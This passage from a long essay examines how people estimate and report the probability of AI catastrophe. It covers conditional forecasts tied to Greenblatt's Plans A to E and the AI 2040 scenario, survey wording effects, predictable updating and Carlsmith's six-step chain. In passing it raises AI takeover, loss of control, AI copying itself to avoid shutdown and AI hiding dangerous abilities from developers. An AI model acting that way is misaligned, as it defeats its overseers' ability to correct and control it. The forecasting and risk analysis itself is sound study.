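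Harms makes a similar charge with two examples. He asks the reader how likely she is to say "Zimbabwe" in the next 60 seconds. A hidden observer could reasonably estimate the odds, but the reader would do better to ask herself whether she wants to say it. In the other example, Harms imagines telling his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She might take this to mean that he doesn't believe in the marriage and reply with 14%. He would then raise his own estimate, and their estimates would keep rising until they divorced. He thinks a couple would do better to discuss what might endanger the marriage, or to ask each other whether they want to stay married.

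"Zimbabwe" is about how a person thinks about her own choices, while the divorce example shows what happens when she announces a forecast to someone whose choices depend on hers. Harms worries that AI companies and governments are in that position. A leader who says he doesn't expect his rivals to slow down also signals that he doesn't intend to slow down himself, which gives them another reason to race.

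Suppose Carol is right about the risks, and two countries would each slow down if they expected the other to. The risk is 80% if both expect a race and therefore race, and 5% if both expect restraint and therefore hold back. Each forecast is correct as long as both governments believe it, so neither can find the right number just by studying AI more closely, and they first have to decide what they will do.

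Harms doesn't object to people worrying about climate change, but if they give a 50% chance that temperatures will rise by two degrees this century, he would like them to add "if we keep going down this path". He wants people who talk about AI to do the same.

### Forecasting what one can change

One reader told Harms that he put the probability of his saying "Zimbabwe" close to 0%, because he was alone at his computer, had no reason to speak and didn't plan to. He said this estimate already took account of his plans, just as his estimate for AI took account of his own efforts. Harms agreed that people can assign probabilities to things they largely control. But he said that the reader's 0% depended on a choice, and that people who lose sight of their power to choose can mistake a forecast for a fact about the world. Harms's concession makes fatalism a risk of using the number carelessly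 rather than a reason to think the number is meaningless.

A reader of Nielsen's essay defended p(doom) by comparing it with common questions, such as whether our side will win the war or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals. Those questions are worth asking even though the answers depend hugely on what people choose to do. He also thought complacency did more harm than despair. In his view, many people at AI companies assume things will probably be fine, so they keep building their careers and avoid making trouble. He argued that this might be defensible if the risk were 5%, but not if doom is the default outcome. He and Nielsen were worried about the same people, and he wanted more of them to have a high p(doom).

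Someone can also expect to lose and still try to win. Another commenter imagined captaining a high school football team in an exhibition match against top professionals. He would look for unusual strategies and play as hard as he could, but he'd be a fool to expect to win. He calls himself a pessimist about AI, works to make things better, and dislikes it when people treat his pessimism as a character flaw. He thinks the trouble is that "optimistic" can describe either a forecast or a willingness to try. Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction when he talks about log odds. The commenter conceded that most people confuse the two, and that public talk about the odds may therefore be bad messaging.

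There is some anecdotal evidence of people reacting in each way. A forecaster wrote that when his p(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, he thought extra hard about whether he was doing the most helpful things he could. When it fell from 80% to 60%, he became more confident that his work could succeed. He wondered whether he had cause and effect the right way round. A commenter argued that if AI progress speeds up, very few people will have any control over the outcome, so almost nobody else has a reason to care whether AI kills everyone. He found this freeing. His view is very fatalistic, but a conditional estimate wouldn't have changed it, because he could accept that the risk is 80% in a race and 5% in a slowdown and still say that he has no influence over which one happens.

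### One person and many

His point about influence is a problem for the critics. One of them used to tell people that it isn't sensible to give a probability for something that depends on your own actions. They asked whether he really thought he could personally change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent, which he admitted was a pretty good reply. Another commenter estimated that P(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst choices. He agreed that international action would make doom much less likely, but thought even his greatest effort would barely change the chance of such action. For someone in his position, P(doom) and P(doom | he does all he can) are almost equal.

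The critics answer that many other people have similar information and values, face the same choice and will probably reach the same decision by the same reasoning. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, a person should count only the effects of her own act. Under some rival theories, she should reason as if she were choosing for everyone whose decision comes from the same reasoning, which is one way to explain why voting in a large election can make sense. If one person's effort lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points and 1,000 people decide as she does, their shared choice lowers it by about 10 points, assuming the effects add up.

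The size of such a group is disputed. A sceptic in the same discussion thought almost no two decision procedures in the world are correlated in the required way. Someone answered that procedures usually share ancestors, through evolution or design, and that those that communicate become more alike. The sceptic said this might change his mind, but suspected that the correlation falls exponentially as procedures diverge. If so, the group could contain a handful of people rather than 1,000.

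The board of an AI company can decide together without a special theory of choice, and so can a government or a few hundred engineers who threaten to resign. For these groups, the gap between P(doom | we race) and P(doom | we slow down) may be large. The reply about small influence is therefore much weaker for the people who provoked Nielsen's complaint than for a private citizen on a forum. If the head of an AI company gives his p(doom) without saying what his company will do, he omits a factor that he controls.

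### Christiano's estimates without any effort

Christiano said that his 2023 figures assumed people would do their best to prevent disaster. One reader wanted to estimate the risk separately from society's response. The reader put the chance of doom above 95% unless society changed radically, but was reluctant to put a firm number on whether it would. Christiano replied that he might give a 50% chance of AI takeover with no policy effort, compared with his 22% with realistic efforts. He was somewhat optimistic that companies would deal with the problem even without policy effort, because they want to make good products and because their staff and leaders are at least modestly concerned.

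He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for a takeover by the AI systems that humans build, so it should be compared with his 15%. He put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80 to 90% if nobody ever made any effort and nothing else went wrong first.

| Outcome | With realistic efforts | With no effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% | About 50% |
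| Those systems or their successors take over | 22% | 80–90% |

In both rows, effort removes at least 70% of the risk. Comparing 22% with 50% would make the reduction look like 56%. Christiano evidently expected people to do a great deal about the problem, which a reader couldn't tell from the 22% figure alone.

He also warned that "no effort" didn't seem like a fully coherent counterfactual. Government policy is hard to separate from voluntary measures, and a company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is improving its product but also doing some safety work. In the world he had in mind, companies sold AI systems to police forces and armies, which used them to enforce the law and win wars, but governments didn't pass a set of new laws against AI. When someone asked how much more pessimistic he would be if every alignment researcher left to play professional tennis, he said that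 his estimates had little to do with current alignment research and that his main uncertainty was how hard the problem would turn out to be.

The reader's 95% was conditional on whatever people tried being insufficient, rather than on nobody trying. That condition comes close to assuming the answer, because if the safeguards are inadequate, only luck can prevent doom. So some of the gap between 95% and 50% came from the different conditions. Christiano thought a real disagreement remained, since he had not yet heard a convincing argument that takeover was a very strong default. He added that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

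In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, describes a "minimal-dignity" future in which the groups that work on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no highly surprising discoveries. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even then. This baseline is easier to picture because it starts from a level of effort that people can observe. That level changes over time, so an estimate of this kind should include the date from which it assumes effort stops growing.

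### If someone builds superintelligence with present techniques

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes a simpler division, in which people at least separate the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. The first figure reflects how hard it is to survive the arrival of superintelligence, and the difference between the two reflects how competently the forecaster expects humanity to behave. The division is also meant to make p(doom) less of a badge for people's general mood. Carol would have to report something like 80% and 20%, and nobody could then mistake her for someone who thinks the technology is safe.

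Some well-known claims are already conditional on what people do. For example, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, and the book's argument is about superintelligence built with methods like today's. A reader can accept the argument and still give a low p(doom) if she is confident that nobody will build superintelligence that way.

One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with only present techniques. Its developers will use whatever techniques they have by then, and much of the argument about AI risk is over whether those will be good enough. An estimate that assumes present techniques could therefore drastically overstate the danger. He also predicted that people would keep quoting the conditional figure as if it were a forecast of what will happen. He expected this to cause a lot of frustrating conversations, because people disagree widely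 about how far apart the two figures are.

The objection is good if "present techniques" means the exact methods in use on the day someone asks. It is less damaging if the phrase covers everything researchers are likely to develop, at their current pace and with their current resources, before someone builds superintelligence. The condition is then about how much time and effort people put in, and it makes sense to ask how the risk would change with more of both.

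### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five such conditions, Plans A to E. Each plan needs less political will than the one before it and gives people less time to work on safety before they have to proceed. In most of the plans, that time is a lead, meaning how long a project can slow down before a rival catches up. The plans also refer to a handoff, the point at which humans leave further AI development and safety work to the AI systems.

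| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend about ten years on extensive safety work while AI progress stays slow and controlled |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of one to three years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of two to nine months on safety, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
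| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the institutions around it | Use a limited amount of computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Make hardly any dedicated effort, so the priority for people outside is to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. His later overall estimate of 35 to 40% by 2040 also depends on what he expects companies and governments to do. If he expected them to act differently, he could have given 10% or 70% while holding the same view of the technology.

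To see what the conditional figures add, suppose that Plans A and E are the only possibilities and that each has a 50% chance. The total risk is

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 75% = 41%

Now suppose that a political campaign moves ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan A:

0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 75% = 34.2%

The campaign has cut the risk by 6.8 points, which is the ten points of probability it moved from one plan to the other multiplied by the 68-point gap in risk between them. Someone else might give 41% under both plans, perhaps because she thinks alignment is either easy enough for a careless company or too hard for a careful one. Her total is also 41%, but the campaign would not reduce it. If both people reported only a p(doom), an organisation deciding whether to fund the campaign could not tell that one thought it extremely valuable and the other thought it useless.

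The 6.8 points may be too high even for someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures. Governments that agreed on Plan A would probably be unusually competent or have seen frightening evidence, and either could lower the risk by itself. Part of the 68-point gap would then come from those conditions rather than from the plan, and a campaign that pushed a reluctant government into the same plan might achieve less. A person can use a conditional probability to estimate how much good an action would do only if she can rule out explanations like this.

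Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of staff and leaders at AI companies. The benefit of working on a plan depends on how likely people are to follow it, as well as on how much the work would improve it. The commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* who defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover said that he constantly weighs whether to work on worlds like Plan A or Plan D, and that he can't do this without estimating how his actions would change the risk of takeover in each.

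### The plans in 2026

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, which wrote both this scenario and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

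Some of the plan letters have changed meaning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan B now involves sabotaging rival projects to gain time, and Plan D is a race to superintelligence. There is no Plan E, and a new Plan S would shut down AI development. Greenblatt's 2025 percentages therefore may not apply to the 2026 plans.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Under current race conditions, he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. If the chance of Plan A rose from 5% to 20% and the chance of racing fell by the same 15 points, the total risk would fall by more than 5 points (15% of the gap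 between 15% and something over 50%). This calculation counts loss of control as a catastrophe.

When the host asked whether humanity would solve alignment given enough time, Kokotajlo said "Yes, probably", but only if humanity carries out Plan A really well. His all-things-considered view is that people won't solve the problem in time. Someone who heard only the second answer could conclude that he thinks alignment is hopeless.

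These researchers are also evidence against the idea that a gloomy forecast stops people from acting. Greenblatt said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that it seemed worthwhile to push for something like it, and Kokotajlo thought it was good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. But both are professional forecasters of a sort, and may find it easier than most people to separate what they expect from what they are trying to achieve.

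The middle plans can look worse once someone writes out their assumptions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a supplement on what a company should do under Plan C, which its writers describe as a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months, and that its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. They also assume that these leaders tend to press on and will accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chance of winning. The supplement calls takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan, and its writers expect companies to act much less reasonably in practice.

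Other people give very different numbers for similar conditions. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or a loss of real human control at 98% if the major AI companies carry on roughly as they have. He thought that regulating their research while allowing it to continue would hardly lower the risk, and preferred a complete ban on new models. One of the people behind the scenario replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Both had said which policy they meant, so they could go straight to arguing about whether a ban was feasible and what its downsides would be.

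Even a scenario as long as *AI 2040* doesn't fully specify what an estimate should assume people will do. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. A real government could sign the same treaty and then make a string of bad decisions. Greenblatt thinks a partial or lower-quality version of the plan would still work fairly well. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. His estimate of the risk if governments attempt Plan A could therefore be much lower than his estimate if they follow it to the end.

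## Getting a number out of someone's judgement

People may give very different answers depending on how they have to write the number down, even when the question specifies the outcome, the date and the policy it assumes. The most extreme known case is a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 forecasting tournament. It first asked for percentages, and the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The experts had said 6% and 3%, and the superforecasters 1% and 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think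 about existential risks* that he wondered at first whether the tournament had taught him anything that random people on the internet couldn't have.

The institute then surveyed the same group again. This time it showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

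| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the ten examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The median graduate now thought human extinction this century was less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. Karger suspects that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also mentioned Lina Khan. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, a *New York Times* podcast asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She answered about 15%, after saying she had to be an optimist.

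The survey can't show what caused the fall, because the institute changed several things at once. It asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples, some of them extremely rare events. People were also answering for the second time, and being asked again can make people think something was wrong with their first answer.

Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament, disagreed about which change to the survey had the most effect. One reader blamed the format, because people mostly see percentages in cases like elections, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, and odds in cases like lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed two new versions of the survey. The first would give the same rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. The second would keep the odds but use more common events, such as rolling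 a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

The institute later tried something similar by removing the rarest events from its list. Several people then chose the lowest remaining number. Karger said they might be badly miscalibrated or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were just trying to say that, their "1 in 10 million" was not an estimate in the ordinary sense, and perhaps their 2% wasn't either.

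A few odd respondents can't explain the result, because the institute's figures are medians. At least half of the graduates who answered must have put extinction at 1 in 15 million or lower. A few respondents can explain some similar results, though. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely once they knew the probability of every route to it, and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

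An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the people in the tournament. The employee reasoned that the wording would influence most of the experts less because they already had considered views, and that superforecasters are more used to switching between probabilities and odds. The reader who had blamed the format agreed, but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be huge. He imagined the superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction dropping by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. Both would then be roughly 1 in 300,000, and the disagreement between the groups would almost disappear. The institute had not tried the second wording on either group when Karger gave his interview in September 2024.

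### Three wordings for AI researchers

A survey of specialists shows a smaller wording effect that is harder to dismiss as innumeracy. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the group ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part. Each of them saw one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random:

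| What is the probability of… | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and in principle the group that saw the narrower question could have been more pessimistic. That is unlikely with samples of this size. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about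 2.7 times the standard error, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. The medians exaggerate the gap, however, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can therefore move the median from 5% to 10%.

Researchers may have given the narrower question a higher probability because naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group about a deadly flood somewhere in North America and another about a deadly flood set off by an earthquake in California. The second group gave the higher probability. Some researchers may also have read the narrower question as a conditional one, about what would happen if humans couldn't control AI. A higher answer would then be coherent, but AI Impacts hadn't asked that question.

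The time limit made surprisingly little difference. The mean for the next 100 years was slightly lower than the mean with no limit, as it should be, but the medians were the same. Taken literally, the equal medians mean the typical researcher expected nearly all of the danger within a century. They could also mean that many researchers gave the date little thought.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Researchers who were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. Others were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers implied 34 years. The survey also asked some people about automating every occupation instead of every task, and the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues count these effects as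 evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

AI Impacts still doubts that a researcher who says 5% means something like 1 in a million. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it would be odd if the many people who answered 10% or 50% were also trying to express a tiny chance. The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the institute's graduates gave a median of 5% before they moved to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. If people usually decided 5% was a mistake after more thought, the first group's numbers should be lower. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it, so this is only moderate evidence.

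### Why the 2023 figures are out of date

The "5%" that people still quote as the view of AI researchers dates from the autumn of 2023. The same respondents expected it to be about 22 years before AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had produced the mathematical results that helped to change Christiano's view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, warns that findings from a few years ago may no longer hold.

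The obvious replacement would be AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but its results have been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in July 2025, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that they should be out soon. They were still missing in March 2026, when the creator of Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the next survey's median, extended the deadline to wait for them.

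*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a newer survey, which put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. This result can't replace the researchers' estimate or show how much opinion changed in the more than two years between the surveys, because the respondents and the question also differed. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they picked from bands instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added a parenthesis specifying that AI development is "unimpeded", which makes the estimate conditional on nobody slowing it down.

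### The same person on different days

One person's answer to the same question can also vary. When Christiano published his 2023 estimates, he warned that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without having learned anything new. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

A probability of 33% is odds of about 1 to 2, and 66% is about 2 to 1, so the odds Christiano gives could differ by a factor of four without any change in his evidence. Shah's remark that he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day implies a factor of nearly five. Christiano's one-year figure recently rose from 4% to roughly 10%, which multiplies the odds by only about 2.7. If his smaller estimates vary as much as his larger ones, noise could explain some of that rise.

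Even so, the noise is small compared with the disagreements between people. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended up at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 200. Estimates accurate to within a factor of four are easily good enough to separate those groups, but not to show whether one member of the concerned group is more worried than another.

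### Yudkowsky's case against converting intuitions

Yudkowsky argued against this kind of number long before p(doom) became popular. In his 2008 essay "When (Not) To Use Probabilities", he accepted that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning, but said that people often do better without calculating. Someone who wants to catch a ball should watch it and run, because she would probably drop it if she stopped to assign probabilities to the places where it might land. He thought gut feelings of uncertainty were similar, and that a person who translates one into "one in a thousand" has no reason to expect such events to happen one time in a thousand.

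His main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had written papers explaining why it couldn't destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on catastrophic risks gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would be fatal if they were. Yudkowsky accepted that safety papers can contain mistakes, but he objected to making the point seem more authoritative with figures that the speaker had more or less made up. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He preferred to debate a general rule, such as whether to ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe, because people would then think of more past cases and consequences.

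He applied the same principle to himself in 2021, in a long critique of attempts to forecast when AI would match humans. He wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about the date into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions. He made a related complaint about distorted intuitions in his later thread on p(doom).

The institute's public survey largely supports him. If the same people can turn the same vague feeling into 5% or 1 in 15 million, then the number mostly reflects the method of conversion. But the comparison with catching a ball also weakens his case. People catch balls well because they have practised on thousands of throws and seen immediately whether they missed. Nobody has had such practice with human extinction, so the raw intuition may be no more reliable than the number.

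Yudkowsky also admitted in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050. Anyone who chooses a career or supports a treaty because of AI risk is acting as if the risk were above some level, even if they never state that level. AI Impacts defends its surveys on similar grounds. It argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about the future, and may as well use the guesses of people who know the field.

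### What numbers do better than words

The most common alternative to giving a number is to use words like "likely" or "a real risk", which are even vaguer. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent helped write an intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

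In September 2026, Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 40%. His estimate of 4% for the next year rules out 40%, even if it is only accurate to within a factor of four in odds.

Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs fit together. Someone who calls an AI takeover "unlikely" and extinction through an AI takeover "quite possible" may not notice any tension. If she writes 5% and 8%, she has to change one of them. Nobody would have spotted the anomaly in the AI Impacts survey if the researchers had answered in words. Yudkowsky granted in 2008 that putting numbers on feelings can expose inconsistencies, though it may not show how to fix them.

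Researchers can partly test whether one format gives more accurate numbers than another. They can't check a probability of extinction, but they know roughly how likely people are to die from lightning or a falling fridge. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such cases. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce better estimates of small probabilities, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

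### Ranges and resilience

Someone who doubts her own estimate of 10% can give a range instead, and analysts of AI risk have started to do this formally. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that puts each risk in a band and records the assumptions behind it, partly because AI systems lack the long history of failures needed to calculate an exact figure. The paper also lists getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an unsolved problem. Using a band doesn't solve it, because someone still has to choose where the band begins and ends.

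An honest range can be very wide. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects precedents that people use to think about superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how Freitas Groff combined and interpreted them, they supported a prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The two ends would justify very different policies, but the range is a useful warning against basing a confident estimate on a single precedent.

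A range such as "5 to 20%" also needs an explanation, because it might cover the answers a person gives on different days, the views she thinks reasonable people could hold, or the places where her own view might end up after more research. In the last case, it is clearer to give one number and say how far new evidence would move it. Suppose Erin and Frank both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10%. Erin has read everything she can find and expects the next year's research to leave her between 9% and 11%. Frank thinks one forthcoming study will change his estimate, with an 80% chance of lowering it to 2% and a 20% chance of raising it to 42%. Frank, unlike Erin, has a good reason to wait for the study before making important decisions.

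### Predictable updating

Frank's figures pass a test that many people's estimates would fail. If he multiplies each possible future credence by its probability and adds the results, he gets back to his present one:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%

If someone reasons consistently, their credence now equals the average credence they expect to have later. If Frank expected his credence to be 20% on average after the study, he would have no good reason to wait and should say 20% now.

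Carlsmith applied this rule to himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In his 2021 report he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later his estimate was above 10%. He had long expected AI systems to become much more capable, yet the danger felt more real when he saw newer models. He suspected that many people would react like this repeatedly as AI improved. He advised readers to imagine how worried they will be when advanced AI is plainly visible, and to be appropriately worried already.

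Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% but says she would raise it to 20% if AI systems took over most of the research at AI companies. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that this will happen within three years. Even if her estimate would fall to zero otherwise, it should now be at least 0.8 × 20%, or 16%. To be consistent, she has to raise her 5%, lower her forecast of progress, or decide that the development would frighten her less than she said.

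The rule also limits the probability someone can give to a future rise in her credence. If her credence is now p, she can give at most a p/q chance to ever having good reason to raise it to a higher value q. For example, someone at 5% can think it at most 10% likely that the evidence will one day bring her to 50%.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started with a p(doom) of about 0.1%. They said it would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and they gave that finding a probability of about 1%. These figures are consistent if their p(doom) would fall to about 0.09% without the finding. The drop is small because they already thought the finding very unlikely.

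Someone can fail the test in hindsight without having reasoned badly. Carlsmith's estimate may have doubled because the news was worse than he had reason to expect, which will happen to some people even if everyone reasons perfectly. A person at 5% can also be fairly sure that her estimate will drift down slowly, as long as she allows for a small chance of a large jump up. The test also requires both estimates to be about the same event. Christiano's figures for "the next year" cover a different year each time he gives one, so a rise doesn't by itself show that he changed his mind.

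Estimates that vary from day to day because of noise fail the test. When Christiano says 66% on a pessimistic morning, he can predict that tomorrow's number will probably be lower, even though he expects no good news. The remedy is to ask several times and use a number near the middle.

### How to ask

An interviewer who wants more than a quick reaction could follow these steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI risk, and Karger says it isn't clear whether people estimate small probabilities better after careful thought than they do off the top of their heads.

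1. Write down the outcome, the date and what people are assumed to do, and ask for the reasons before the number.
2. Ask for a percentage first, without supplying any figures that could act as an anchor.
3. Offer reference events that range from common to very rare, then ask for the same probability as "1 in X". Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her that lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Reference events can raise an estimate as well as lower it.
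4. If the two answers differ, show her both and let her decide which one she would act on. Averaging 5% and 1 in 15 million would only hide the problem.
5. Ask about a narrower event and a wider one, such as takeover by 2050 and takeover by 2100, and point out any contradiction.
6. Ask what evidence would change her mind, how likely that evidence is and where she would end up with and without it. Then check that the weighted average matches her present answer.
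7. Repeat the main question a week or two later without reminding her of what she said.

Reporting the result takes more than one number. For example, a forecaster might write, "I put the chance of an AI takeover by 2050 at 12% if there is no treaty, though I said 8% and 17% on other days. I think there is a 25% chance that AI systems will be caught hiding dangerous abilities from their developers by 2028. I'd raise my estimate to about 20% if that happened and lower it to about 9% otherwise."

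## Splitting the estimate into steps or scenarios

A forecaster who distrusts a number that came to her all at once can build one out of smaller numbers. One way is to list the steps that must all happen before a catastrophe and multiply their probabilities, judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The other way is to list separate routes to catastrophe and add up their probabilities, as Christiano did to reach his 46%. Two people can use either method to find where they disagree. But multiplying the probabilities of steps tends to underestimate the total, and adding those of separate routes tends to overestimate it.

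### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave a probability for each step by 2070. Soares later gave his own off-the-cuff figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

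| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at a realistic cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
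| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to the total. Giving all six steps a probability of 70% produces a total of 12%, while 80% produces 26% and 90% produces 53%. Few people could say whether they think a claim about 2070 is 80% or 90% likely, but the choice doubles the total. Carlsmith could have got from 5% to his later figure of more than 10% by raising each of his first five probabilities by 15% (from 40% to 46%, for example). He called the 5% "highly-unstable" from the start. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said his range ran from 0.1% to 40%.

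His reviewers disagreed even more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%. Soares used a shorter version of the chain and got 77%, which is nearly four million times higher.

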